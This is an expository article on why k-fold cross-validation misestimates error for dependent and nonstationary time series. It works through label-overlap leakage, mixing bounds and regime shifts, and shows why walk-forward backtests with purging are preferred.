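# Why cross-validation fails on nonstationary time series, and how backtesting replaces it

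## What does k-fold cross-validation estimate, and what does it assume?

Cross-validation is a family of methods for estimating how well a predictive model will perform on data it was not trained on. Each method trains the model on one part of the available data and measures its errors on another. In k-fold cross-validation, the most common version, an analyst divides the data into k parts, usually five or ten. For each part, the analyst trains a model on the other parts and measures its errors on that part. The analyst then averages the errors across all k parts.

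Cross-validation addresses a problem that Larson noticed in the psychological literature in 1931, which is that a model tested on its own training data looks better than it is. According to Arlot and Celisse's *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2010), Geisser proposed the k-fold version in 1975 as a substitute that needs less computation than leave-one-out, which retrains the model once for every observation. K-fold is now the default across most of machine learning.

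A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a share's daily closing price or a city's hourly electricity demand. Neighbouring values tend to be similar, and the process that produces them can change over the years. Both facts cause problems for k-fold, so many forecasters prefer a walk-forward backtest, which trains only on data up to some past date, tests on what followed, and repeats this from later dates. To understand why, we first need to know what k-fold guarantees when its assumptions hold, and which property of the data each part of that guarantee depends on.

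### From a series to a table of examples

To forecast a series $y_1, \dots, y_T$, say 1,000 daily values, with a learned model, an analyst first turns it into a table. The row for day $t$ holds some features, typically the last $p$ values $x_t = (y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p+1})$, and a target, the value $y_{t+h}$ that the model should predict. Day $t$ is the forecast origin, the last date whose information the forecast may use, and the horizon $h$ is the number of steps from the origin to the target. A learning algorithm takes many such rows and returns a function $\hat f$. A loss function $\ell$ then scores each forecast against the actual value, for instance by the squared difference. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) use a set-up of this form in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, and also allow features to include side information such as trading volume.

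The rows of this table have a time structure, but people use k-fold on it because it looks like any other table in machine learning. A row is complete only once its target has arrived, so at origin $t$ the usable training rows are those from day $t-h$ or earlier. Li (2026) states this condition in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*. With 1,000 days, five lags and a horizon of 20, the first usable row is day 5 and the last is day 980, which leaves 976 rows. Neighbouring rows also share most of their feature values. With five lags, the rows for Tuesday and Wednesday have four in common.

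### The error worth knowing

Suppose for a moment that the rows have nothing to do with time, and that each is an independent draw from one fixed distribution $P$. (Statisticians abbreviate "independent and identically distributed" to i.i.d.) The generalisation error of a fitted model $\hat f$ is then its expected loss on a fresh draw:

$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\hat f(x), y)\big].$$

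This number depends on which training rows the analyst happened to get. Averaging it over all possible training sets of size $n$ gives $L(n) = \mathbb{E}[R(\hat f_n)]$, where $\hat f_n$ is the model trained on $n$ rows. The function $L$ is the learning curve, and it usually falls as $n$ grows.

For a time series this definition is not quite right, because there is no fixed $P$ from which to take a fresh draw. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series data*, replaces it with what he considers the most natural alternative, the expected error on future data that nobody has observed yet. The useful quantity for someone about to put a forecaster to work is therefore the deployment error: the expected loss, on data after the sample ends, of the model trained on the whole sample. For a single forecast made at the end of the sample,

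$$\mathrm{Dep}_T = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f_T(x_T),\, y_{T+h})\big],$$

where $\hat f_T$ is the model trained on every row complete by day $T$. If the model will stay in use for a year, one averages the same expression over the origins in that year. The dates matter. When the distribution changes over time, one and the same fitted model can have different errors at different dates, a complication that appears already in *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008).

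Kuznetsov and Mohri separate the expected error conditional on the history that occurred from the expected error averaged over all the histories that might have occurred. A forecaster at the end of a turbulent week in the markets can expect a larger miss tomorrow than the long-run average, so they face the conditional error. Li uses the averaged error and assumes that the process does not change over time. The deployment error is then the learning curve at the full sample size, $L(n)$, which k-fold comes close to estimating.

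### The procedure and its expectation

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, sets out the standard procedure. In outline:

1. Divide the $n$ rows into $k$ folds $I_1, \dots, I_k$ of equal size.
2. For each fold $j$, train a model $\hat f_{-j}$ on all the rows outside it.
3. Compute that model's loss on every row inside the fold.
4. Average the $n$ losses.

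As a formula,

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{cv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in I_j} \ell\big(\hat f_{-j}(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, the analyst trains five models on 800 rows each, and every row is tested exactly once. The folds can be random subsets (shuffled k-fold) or consecutive blocks of time (contiguous k-fold). For i.i.d. rows, both error estimates have the same expected value, since the order of the rows carries no information.

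That expectation takes four steps to find.

1. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations. So $\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\mathrm{cv}}]$ is the mean of $n$ terms $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat f_{-j}(x_i), y_i)]$, one per row. This step needs no assumption about the data.
2. Take one such term and hold the training rows fixed, which also fixes $\hat f_{-j}$. If test row $i$ is independent of the training rows, knowing them leaves its distribution unchanged. Its expected loss is then the error of $\hat f_{-j}$ on a fresh draw from the distribution of row $i$. This step uses independence.
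3. If every row has the same distribution $P$, a fresh draw from the distribution of row $i$ is a fresh draw from $P$, and the expected loss is $R(\hat f_{-j})$. This step uses identical distribution.
4. Now let the training rows vary. They are $n(k-1)/k$ independent draws from $P$, whichever fold the analyst left out, so the average of $R(\hat f_{-j})$ is the same point on the learning curve for every fold. This step uses both assumptions again, this time for the training rows.

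Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{\mathrm{cv}}\big] = L\!\left(\frac{n(k-1)}{k}\right),$$

which is $L(800)$ in the example. The five training sets overlap heavily (any two share 600 of their 800 rows), but that makes no difference here. Overlap affects how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, and step 1 holds however strongly the folds' errors correlate.

The assumption of identical distribution must also extend to future data, which is easy to miss because the algebra doesn't include this requirement. $L(800)$ is informative about next year only if next year's rows also come from $P$. Even a sample that is i.i.d. through its last day can be a poor guide to later data if the distribution then changes.

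### The gap between 800 and 1,000

Even with ideal data, k-fold estimates the error of a model trained on only part of the dataset. Since more data usually helps, the estimate is usually too high for a model trained on all of it. Arlot and Celisse note that this upward bias follows rigorously whenever the expected error falls as the sample size grows.

How much too high depends on the model. For linear regression with $p$ Gaussian features, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a least-squares fit, a formula reproduced by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) in *Cross-validation* leads to $L(n) = \sigma^2\big(1 + \tfrac{p}{n-p-1}\big)$. Putting in the numbers for five folds and 1,000 rows:

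| Features | $L(800)/\sigma^2$ | $L(1000)/\sigma^2$ | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.006 | 1.005 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.143 | 1.111 | 2.9% |
| 500 | 2.672 | 2.002 | 33% |

The gap is negligible for a small model but substantial for one with half as many features as rows, so comparing the two by 5-fold error is biased against the larger model.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) show in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* that if a model's predictions approach their large-sample limit at rate $n^{-\gamma}$, the k-fold bias shrinks like $n^{-2\gamma}$. Linear regression has $\gamma = 1/2$, so its bias shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the statistical noise, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Some flexible methods, including certain nearest-neighbour models and random forests, can have $\gamma$ of $1/4$ or less. Their bias then shrinks no faster than the noise,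 so the usual confidence intervals around the k-fold estimate miss the model's true performance too often.

The bias can also go the other way. Some learning curves rise in places, and if a model's error goes up between 800 and 1,000 rows, its k-fold score would be too optimistic. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves measured on real classification datasets, contains curves that are significantly non-monotone. Rescaling the features can fix some of them. *LCDB 1.1* calls the earlier conclusion that the large majority of curves are well behaved premature. Expecting k-fold to be slightly pessimistic on i.i.d. data is still a reasonable default, but this is not guaranteed for every algorithm.

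### Whose error, and how precisely

The derivation gives an average over training sets, but the analyst has only one training set and would presumably like to know the error of the model fitted to it. Bates and colleagues show that k-fold is surprisingly bad at estimating this. They study least-squares linear regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance. Given the features, the k-fold estimate depends on the data only through the residuals, and the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients. Residuals and coefficients are independent in this setting, so for judging whether this model is better or worse than average, k-fold on the analyst's own data is no more informative than k-fold on another sample with the same features.

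This matters less if the fitted model's error stays close to the average, which is more likely when the algorithm is stable, meaning that its losses barely change when one training row is removed. Lei's account includes a bound for leave-one-out, the case $k = n$, that goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002. Suppose the loss never exceeds $B$ in size, and removing one row changes it by $\varepsilon_n$ on average. Then the mean squared gap between the estimate and the fitted model's true error is at most $B^2/n + 6B\varepsilon_n$. For a stable algorithm, both terms go to zero as the data grow. K-fold still doesn't reveal whether a training set was lucky or unlucky, but with a stable algorithm and plenty of data, this has little effect on the model's error.

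The precision of k-fold is limited too. Testing a fixed model on $n$ fresh rows estimates its error with a mean squared error of order $1/n$. K-fold also tests on $n$ rows, but Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) prove in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that, for any classification algorithm that minimises its training error, some distribution makes k-fold's mean squared error at least of order $\sqrt{k}/n$. With leave-one-out on 1,000 rows, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.001, up to constant factors. The precision is lower because k-fold reuses data, which makes the errors of different folds correlate.

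No single k is best for every problem. Few folds work well for some algorithms, such as a rule that ignores the features and always predicts the more common label. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, reports that this rule's k-fold error on random labels grows exactly like $\sqrt{k}/n$, and that three folds already reach the ideal order $1/n$. The same authors also give an unstable linear learner for which more folds are better, all the way to leave-one-out. All of these results assume i.i.d. rows.

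### Prices, returns and stationarity

Financial prices violate both parts of the i.i.d. assumption, independence and identical distribution, and the two violations are separate. The autocorrelation of a series at lag $d$ is the correlation between its value at one time and its value $d$ steps later. A series is stationary if its joint distribution does not change over time, and nonstationary otherwise. In a stationary series, any ten consecutive values have the same joint distribution whether they start in 1990 or 2020.

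Neither stationarity nor independence implies the other. Daily temperature anomalies in an unchanging climate would be stationary but not independent, because warm days would still tend to follow warm days. Independent draws whose variance gradually increases every year are nonstationary.

The textbook model of a price is the random walk. Let $P_t$ be the logarithm of the price on day $t$, and let each day add an independent change $r_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

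$$P_t = P_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t.$$

The variances of independent terms add, so for a known starting price $\mathrm{Var}(P_t) = t\sigma^2$, and the spread of possible prices grows without limit. If a typical daily move is 1%, the standard deviation of the log price is 0.1 after 100 days and 0.5 after 2,500 days, roughly ten years of trading. The price levels don't all come from a single distribution $P$, so steps 3 and 4 of the derivation fail. Step 2 also fails, because today's price is yesterday's price plus a small change.

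Unlike price levels, the daily changes $r_t$, called log returns, are i.i.d. by assumption in the random-walk model, so k-fold would be valid on a table of returns. This is a good reason to forecast returns instead of price levels.

Real returns only partly satisfy the independence assumption. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, measured autocorrelations in bonds, currencies, commodities and share indices, using monthly data back to 1871 as well as daily and one-minute data. In these traditional markets, though not in cryptocurrencies, the autocorrelation of returns quickly became indistinguishable from zero. The autocorrelation of *absolute* returns, the size of the moves regardless of direction, decayed slowly, roughly as $d^{-0.45}$ at lag $d$ in the daily data. On that fitted curve it is still about 0.35 after ten days and 0.13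 after a hundred.

Returns can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose $r_t = \sigma_t \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise with mean zero and $\sigma_t$ is a volatility that depends on the recent past. The fresh noise makes the direction of tomorrow's move unpredictable, so returns have zero autocorrelation. But a large move today makes a large move tomorrow more likely. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists this pattern, called volatility clustering, as one of the standard facts about returns. A model that forecasts returns will therefore make small errors in calm periods and large errors in turbulent ones, even if the model never changes.

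It is harder to tell whether such a series is also nonstationary. A series whose volatility swings around a fixed long-run pattern is still stationary, but the pattern itself can also shift. Schnaubelt cites work on stock returns that reports changes in the unconditional variance and abrupt changes of regime. A few decades of data may not be enough to separate the two cases, because we observe only one run of the process. Safari and colleagues, for example, have to assume stationarity in order to estimate an autocorrelation from a single history.

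## How does dependence between neighbouring observations distort the estimate?

Dependence between neighbouring observations distorts the k-fold estimate even if the distribution never changes. The derivation of the estimate's expected value assumes that each test row is independent of the training rows. That assumption fails when Tuesday's row is in the test fold and Monday's and Wednesday's are in the training folds. Expanding the squared error shows how this affects the estimate.

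### The cross term

In *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, Lusompa (2025) writes each target as $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$. Here $\mu_t$ is the conditional mean, the best prediction the features allow, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat y_t$ be the prediction for row $t$ from a model trained without that row. Multiplying out the square gives

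$$(y_t-\hat y_t)^2 = \varepsilon_t^2 + (\mu_t-\hat y_t)^2 + 2\mu_t\varepsilon_t - 2\hat y_t\varepsilon_t .$$

On average the term $2\mu_t\varepsilon_t$ vanishes, because the noise is uncorrelated with the conditional mean. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_t-\hat y_t)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_t-\hat y_t)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y_t\,\varepsilon_t\big].$$

The right-hand side consists of noise that no model can remove, the model's squared error, and a cross term that multiplies prediction by noise. To compare models, an analyst needs the cross term to be zero.

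With i.i.d. rows, the expected product of the prediction and the noise, $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_t\varepsilon_t]$, is zero. For a linear regression, $\hat y_t = x_t\hat\theta$, where the coefficients $\hat\theta$ are estimated from the other rows and so are independent of both $x_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_t\varepsilon_t] = \mathbb{E}[x_t\varepsilon_t]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = 0$. The same holds for any other model, because the training rows contain no information about the noise in the test row.

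In a time series, the training rows often do carry information about that noise. Suppose a positive error on Tuesday usually comes with a positive error on Wednesday. A model trained on Wednesday's target will then predict a little too high for Tuesday when Tuesday's value is also high. This makes $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_t\varepsilon_t]$ positive, so the estimated error comes out too low.

The size of this discount differs between models, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. With a noise variance of 1, a smooth model with squared error 0.10 and no cross term has an expected score of 1.10. A more flexible model has squared error 0.40 but follows the neighbouring targets so closely that $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_t\varepsilon_t] = 0.25$, which gives $1 + 0.40 - 0.50 = 0.90$. The flexible model has the lower score, but on new data, with noise unrelated to the training rows, its expected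 error would be 1.40, compared with 1.10 for the smooth model.

Correlation in the data does not always invalidate k-fold. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) prove in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that, apart from the effect of the smaller training set, the estimate is unbiased if each test fold has the same statistical relation to its training data as future cases will have to the final model's training data. Suppose a table holds many measurements from each of several cities, and measurements from the same city resemble each other. Shuffled k-fold is fine for predicting further measurements from those cities under the same conditions, because knowledge about a city helps equally in the test and in use, but it is too optimistic for predicting measurements from new cities.

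Yuval and Rosset (2025) give the size of the bias in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*. For squared error it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error in use}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\mathrm{cv}}] = 2\Big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i) - \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{new}})\Big),$$

and this holds for any learning model, deep networks included. They derive similar expressions for common classification losses. Their setting assumes independently drawn features, which excludes lagged values of the target, but the comparison it suggests is still the right one for a forecaster. Under shuffled k-fold a typical test day has training days on both sides. A forecaster at the end of the sample has them on one side only.

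### Too little smoothing

Lusompa traces this problem in kernel smoothing to work by Altman in 1990 and Hart in 1991. A kernel smoother estimates a curve at each point by a weighted average of nearby observations, and a bandwidth $w$ sets the width of that neighbourhood. A large bandwidth flattens the curve, while a very small one makes it pass almost through every observation. Analysts often pick the bandwidth with the lowest leave-one-out error.

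De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011), in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, work out the expected value of that error for $n$ equally spaced observations on the interval from 0 to 1. If $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between errors $k$ steps apart, and $K(0)$ is the height of the weighting function at distance zero, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CV}(w)] \approx \sigma^2 + \mathrm{MSE}(w) - \frac{4K(0)}{nw-K(0)}\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma_k .$$

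Here $\mathrm{MSE}(w)$ is the smoother's squared error, and the last term is the cross term. Halving the bandwidth roughly doubles the cross term, because the average then gives more weight to the closest neighbours, whose noise is most like that of the missing point. Cross-validation therefore favours small bandwidths when errors are positively correlated, for a reason unrelated to the curve. Negatively correlated errors lead to too much smoothing.

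A simulation by De Brabanter and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. They added four sets of errors, each more strongly correlated than the last, to the same smooth curve at 200 points. They then chose the bandwidth both by ordinary cross-validation and by a version that corrects for the correlation.

| Correlation of adjacent errors | Bandwidth, ordinary | Bandwidth, corrected |
|---|---|---|
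| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

In the bottom row, ordinary cross-validation has reduced the bandwidth from 18 observation spacings to about one and a half. In large samples, the ideal bandwidth instead grows by the factor $\big(1+2\sum_k\rho_k\big)^{1/5}$, where $\rho_k$ is the autocorrelation of the errors at lag $k$. For errors whose autocorrelation decays geometrically from 0.61 at lag 1, it grows by about a third.

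Even weak positive correlation between neighbouring errors can make cross-validation fit the noise. Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proves that when the errors are sufficiently positively correlated, cross-validation in large samples picks a curve that nearly interpolates the data. For one standard kernel and geometrically decaying autocorrelation, the threshold is a correlation of 0.164 between adjacent errors. Collecting more data doesn't help. Hart simulated a related bandwidth criterion that also assumes uncorrelated errors, with an adjacent correlation of 0.35 and the noisier of two error levels. With 100 observations, the best bandwidth averaged 0.149 and the criterion's choice averaged 0.036, which is about four times too small. With 300 observations, the best bandwidth averaged 0.116 and the criterion's choice averaged 0.010, which is more than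 eleven times too small.

The same criterion gave a bandwidth of 2.1 years for an annual index of European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869, while two versions that allowed for correlation gave 24 and 37 years. Hart remarks that the rough 2.1-year curve interpolates well and would be useful for filling in missing values. This also explains the problem in general, because leave-one-out scores a model on how well it reconstructs a missing observation from the others. When errors are uncorrelated, the best reconstruction is the underlying curve. When each error is $\rho$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, the best reconstruction adds $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(\varepsilon_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t+1})$ to the curve, so a smoother that tracks the neighbours scores well. *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews similar breakdowns and also covers smoothing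 splines and wavelets.

### Interpolating a random walk

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the weight $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}$ approaches one half, so the best guess for a missing day approaches the midpoint of its two neighbours. A random walk is the limiting case, $\rho = 1$.

As before, let $P_t$ be the log price and $r_t$ its daily change, with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose a model sees only the date, and predicts the price on a held-out day by drawing a straight line between the nearest training days, $a$ steps before and $b$ steps after. Let $U$ be the sum of the $a$ changes leading up to day $t$ and $V$ the sum of the $b$ changes following it. The two training prices are then $P_t - U$ and $P_t + V$. The line gives them weights $\frac{b}{a+b}$ and $\frac{a}{a+b}$, so the prediction misses $P_t$ by

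$$\frac{aV - bU}{a+b}.$$

Since $U$ and $V$ are independent with variances $a\sigma^2$ and $b\sigma^2$, the variance of this error is

$$\frac{a^2 b\,\sigma^2 + b^2 a\,\sigma^2}{(a+b)^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

With both adjacent days in the training set, $a=b=1$ and the error variance is $\sigma^2/2$. A one-step forecast can't have an error variance below $\sigma^2$, because tomorrow's change is independent of everything known today. So cross-validation gives a model with no forecasting ability half the error variance of the best possible forecast.

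The cross term accounts for the whole discrepancy. Given the previous day's price, the conditional mean is $P_{t-1}$ and the noise is $r_t$. The interpolated prediction is $P_{t-1} + \frac12(r_t + r_{t+1})$, which contains half of $r_t$, the change it is supposed to predict. The noise contributes $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error, the prediction's squared deviation from the conditional mean contributes $\sigma^2/2$, and the cross term contributes $-2\cdot\sigma^2/2 = -\sigma^2$, for a total of $\sigma^2/2$.

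The size of this effect on a k-fold estimate depends on how the folds are chosen. In shuffled 5-fold, each neighbouring day is in the training set about four times out of five, and averaging $\frac{ab}{a+b}$ over the resulting gaps gives an error variance of about $0.58\sigma^2$. Contiguous 5-fold on 1,000 days leaves out 200 days at a time, and for a block in the middle of the sample, the average error variance of the interpolation is about $34\sigma^2$. This is far too high as an estimate of the one-step error, but too low for the task it most resembles, forecasting the next 200 days from the last known price, where the average error variance is about $100\sigma^2$. Interpolation has a smaller error because it also uses the price just after the block, which a forecaster doesn't have.

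### Skill on pure noise

Forecasting returns instead of prices would remove the dependence in this example, but the target, also called the label, can reintroduce it.

Suppose an analyst wants a forecast, every day, of the return over the next $H$ days. The label for day $t$ is $Y_t = r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+H}$, and the label $d$ days later is $Y_{t+d} = r_{t+d+1} + \dots + r_{t+d+H}$. If $d$ is less than $H$, the two sums have $H-d$ returns in common. Their covariance is $(H-d)\sigma^2$, each has variance $H\sigma^2$, and so

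$$\mathrm{corr}(Y_t, Y_{t+d}) = \frac{H-d}{H},$$

falling to zero at $d = H$. With a 20-day horizon, labels on adjacent days share 19 of their 20 returns and have a correlation of 0.95, even though the returns themselves are independent.

Li built an experiment on this fact, using 3,000 independent draws from a normal distribution as simulated daily returns. Each label was the sum of the next 20 returns. The features were four moving averages of past returns that give recent days more weight, with half-lives of 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. The model was one-nearest-neighbour regression, which finds the training row with the most similar features and copies its label. Li scored it by the correlation between predictions and actual labels, averaged over 8 random seeds. The true score is zero because past returns in this series hold no information about future returns.

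Shuffled 5-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of +0.318, with a standard error of 0.012. Contiguous 5-fold gave +0.004 with the same model and data. A walk-forward backtest gave +0.017, and a single hold-out on the last fifth of the sample gave +0.044. These two schemes trained only on the past and left a 20-day gap before the test data. Both estimates are within two standard errors of zero.

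The false skill arises because moving averages change slowly, so the row with the most similar features is often the day before or after the test day. That row's label is nearly the same as the test label. Both neighbours leak information from the future. Although day $t-1$ is in the past, its label includes returns up to day $t+19$, so it would not yet be complete at forecast origin $t$.

With contiguous folds, the same leak occurs only near the edges where a test block meets training data. Each of the five test blocks has 600 rows, and only the 19 rows nearest each of these edges have labels that overlap a training label. There are eight such edges across the five blocks, so the leak affects 152 rows, or 5% of the sample.

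Li also varied the distance directly by removing all training rows within $g$ days of each test row. The table shows the reported correlation next to the correlation between the test label and the nearest remaining training label.

| Days removed on each side ($g$) | Reported correlation | Label correlation at distance $g+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.340 | 0.95 |
| 2 | +0.134 | 0.85 |
| 4 | +0.071 | 0.75 |
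| 8 | +0.023 | 0.55 |
| 12 | +0.004 | 0.35 |
| 16 | about 0 | 0.15 |

The false skill falls much faster than the overlap. A leaked label inflates the score only if the model uses it, and after a week or so the features have changed enough that the most similar row is usually elsewhere in the sample. The size of the effect is therefore specific to this combination of features and model. One-nearest-neighbour regression is close to a worst case because it copies a single label, and a model that averages over many rows would presumably show less false skill. Still, when a backtest looks too good, Li advises suspecting a nearby training row first.

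### A bound on the leakage

Autocorrelation is an incomplete guide to how far apart training and test rows need to be, since returns can be uncorrelated and still dependent through their volatility. Mixing coefficients capture dependence of every kind. The version that Li uses, the β-mixing coefficient, compares two probability distributions. One is the actual joint distribution of everything up to some day $s$ and everything from day $s+d$ onwards. The other keeps the same past and the same future but makes them independent of each other. The coefficient is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event $A$, at the worst choice of $s$:

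$$\beta(d) = \sup_s\,\sup_A\,\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{actual}}(A) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{independent}}(A)\big|.$$

The coefficient $\beta(d)$ is 0 if the past gives no information about the series from $d$ steps later onward, and it can't exceed 1. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) defines it in an equivalent form and calls a process β-mixing if $\beta(d)$ goes to zero as $d$ grows. According to the survey *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions*, Volkonskii and Rozanov introduced the condition and credited it to Kolmogorov. In many textbook models, dependence fades quickly. *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) cites a proof that $\beta(d)$ shrinks geometrically for stationary ARMA processes, which build each value from a few past values and random shocks, provided the shocks have a probability density.

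Now take a test row, and let $\delta$ be the distance from it to the nearest later training row. Suppose the loss never exceeds $M$ in size. Li compares the expected loss on this row with what it would be if the later training data came from an independent copy of the series. The difference is the leakage bias from the future, and it satisfies

$$|\text{leakage bias}| \le 2M\,\beta(\delta).$$

The proof uses a coupling, a way of constructing two random objects side by side. Berbee's lemma gives an independent copy of the later training data that differs from the real data with probability at most $\beta(\delta)$. The loss changes only if the copy differs, and then by at most $2M$. Training data before the test row add a similar term, with their own distance to that row in place of $\delta$.

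The bound doesn't depend on the amount of later training data. In both shuffled and contiguous 5-fold cross-validation, up to four fifths of the sample can be training data from after a test point, but with shuffling nearly every test row has a later training row within a few steps. If dependence fades as $\beta(d) = e^{-d/5}$ and $M=1$, the bound is 1.64 at a distance of one step and 0.005 at thirty. Purging, which deletes training rows whose labels overlap the test labels, increases this distance.

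The bound is often weak as a numerical guarantee. In Li's own experiment, anyone who knew every row up to day $s$, including the labels, could solve for the next 20 returns one at a time, and the features of later rows reveal the same returns. Because past and future rows share these exact numbers, $\beta(d)$ equals 1 for every $d$ below 20. The bound is then $2M$, the most that two averages of such a loss can differ, even though the measured false skill has nearly disappeared by $d=13$. Li also proves a sharper version that counts only the dependence that can affect a given algorithm's loss, and uses it to explain why k-fold can work for autoregressions with uncorrelated errors. Neither version gives the sign of the bias, and squared error on normally distributed returns has no finite $M$ unless the analyst caps it.

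Dependence can also fade too slowly for gaps to be practical. The autocorrelation in the size of daily market moves, for example, fades so slowly that a volatility forecaster would need very wide gaps. For other series, the bound is tight but doesn't help. Independent draws whose variance grows every year have $\beta(d)=0$ at every distance, so no information leaks from one row to another, but the average error over past years is still too low an estimate for the next year.

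## Why does k-fold fail when the process itself changes?

When rows are drawn independently from a drifting distribution, no information leaks between them, so purging has no leakage to remove. K-fold still misestimates the error. In the derivation of the k-fold estimate's expected value, step 2 still holds, but steps 3 and 4 fail because they require identically distributed rows.

Let $P_t$ be the distribution of row $t$, and let $R_t(f)$ be the expected loss of a fixed model $f$ on a fresh draw from $P_t$. For independent rows, the expected value of the k-fold estimate is then

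$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{\mathrm{cv}}\big] = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[R_t(\hat f_{-j(t)})\big],$$

where $j(t)$ is the fold that contains row $t$. The deployment error for the next row is $\mathbb{E}[R_{n+1}(\hat f_n)]$. These differ in two ways, apart from the size of the training set. K-fold averages over all the past distributions instead of using the next one, and most of its models train on rows from both before and after the test row. Li points out that such a model has already seen the regime it is tested in (a regime is a stretch of time over which the distribution stays roughly the same), while the deployed model has no data from the future. An embargo, a further gap between a test block and the training data that follow it, does not help, because the training data beyond the gap still come from the same regime.

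### A series whose mean shifts

Suppose we have 100 independent observations with noise variance 1. The mean is 0 for the first 80 observations and 2 for the last 20 and all future ones. The model predicts the average of its training data. If we ignore the noise in that average, a prediction $m$ has expected squared error $1+m^2$ on an early observation and $1+(2-m)^2$ on a late one.

| Model | Late share of training data | Prediction | Test data | Expected squared error |
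|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold, average fold | 16 of 80 | 0.4 | 16 early, 4 late | 1.64 |
| Contiguous 5-fold, blocks 1 to 4 | 20 of 80 | 0.5 | 20 early | 1.25 |
| Contiguous 5-fold, block 5 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 20 late | 5.00 |
| Deployed model | 20 of 100 | 0.4 | future | 3.56 |

Shuffled 5-fold therefore reports about 1.64, and contiguous 5-fold reports $(4\times1.25+5.00)/5 = 2.00$. The deployed model incurs 3.56, about twice either estimate.

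Shuffled k-fold measures the right error on the late observations, $1+(2-0.4)^2 = 3.56$, but these make up only a fifth of the sample, and the error on the other four fifths is 1.16. In contiguous k-fold, the last block tests a model trained on no late observations. This overstates the error of the deployed model, which is trained on 20 of them, but averaging in the four easy blocks brings the estimate below the true value.

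A longer history makes the estimate worse. If the sample has 1,000 observations and only the last 20 have mean 2, shuffled 5-fold estimates an error of about 1.08, but the deployed model's error is 4.84. If the data were i.i.d., more observations would bring the two numbers closer together.

The example so far mainly shows old data outweighing new data. A different problem appears when a model has trained on the regime it is tested on. Suppose the model has the date as a feature and fits a separate mean on each side of a date it chooses. Under shuffled 5-fold, it finds the break at observation 80 and gets an error of 1.00, which is also its deployment error if the mean stays at 2. If the mean then moves to 4, the deployed model still predicts 2 and its error is 5.00. The shuffled score doesn't reflect this risk, because every fold's model trained on examples from both regimes. The score on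 the last contiguous block does reflect it, because that block's model trained only on early observations, so it predicts 0 and gets an error of 5.00.

### Changes in mean, in variance and in the relation

In the example only the mean moves. The mean of European electricity prices moved much further. *Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023) reports that the average day-ahead price rose from around 30 euros per megawatt-hour before the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022 to around 200 during it, with peaks up to 800. Forecast accuracy for Danish, French, German, Dutch and Norwegian prices also had breaks between the end of July and the end of November 2021, according to *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024).

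A change in variance can make the k-fold score wrong even when the best forecast stays the same. Suppose the mean in the example stays at 0 and the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 after observation 80. The best forecast is always 0, but both versions of k-fold report a mean squared error of $0.8\times1+0.2\times4 = 1.6$, while the deployed model's is 4. Electricity prices were extremely volatile in 2022. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) finds that the mean absolute and root mean squared errors of several forecasting models fell by almost half from 2022 to 2023. Price levels fell as well, so this is not a pure change in variance, but an average error over both years would still be too low for 2022 and too high for 2023.

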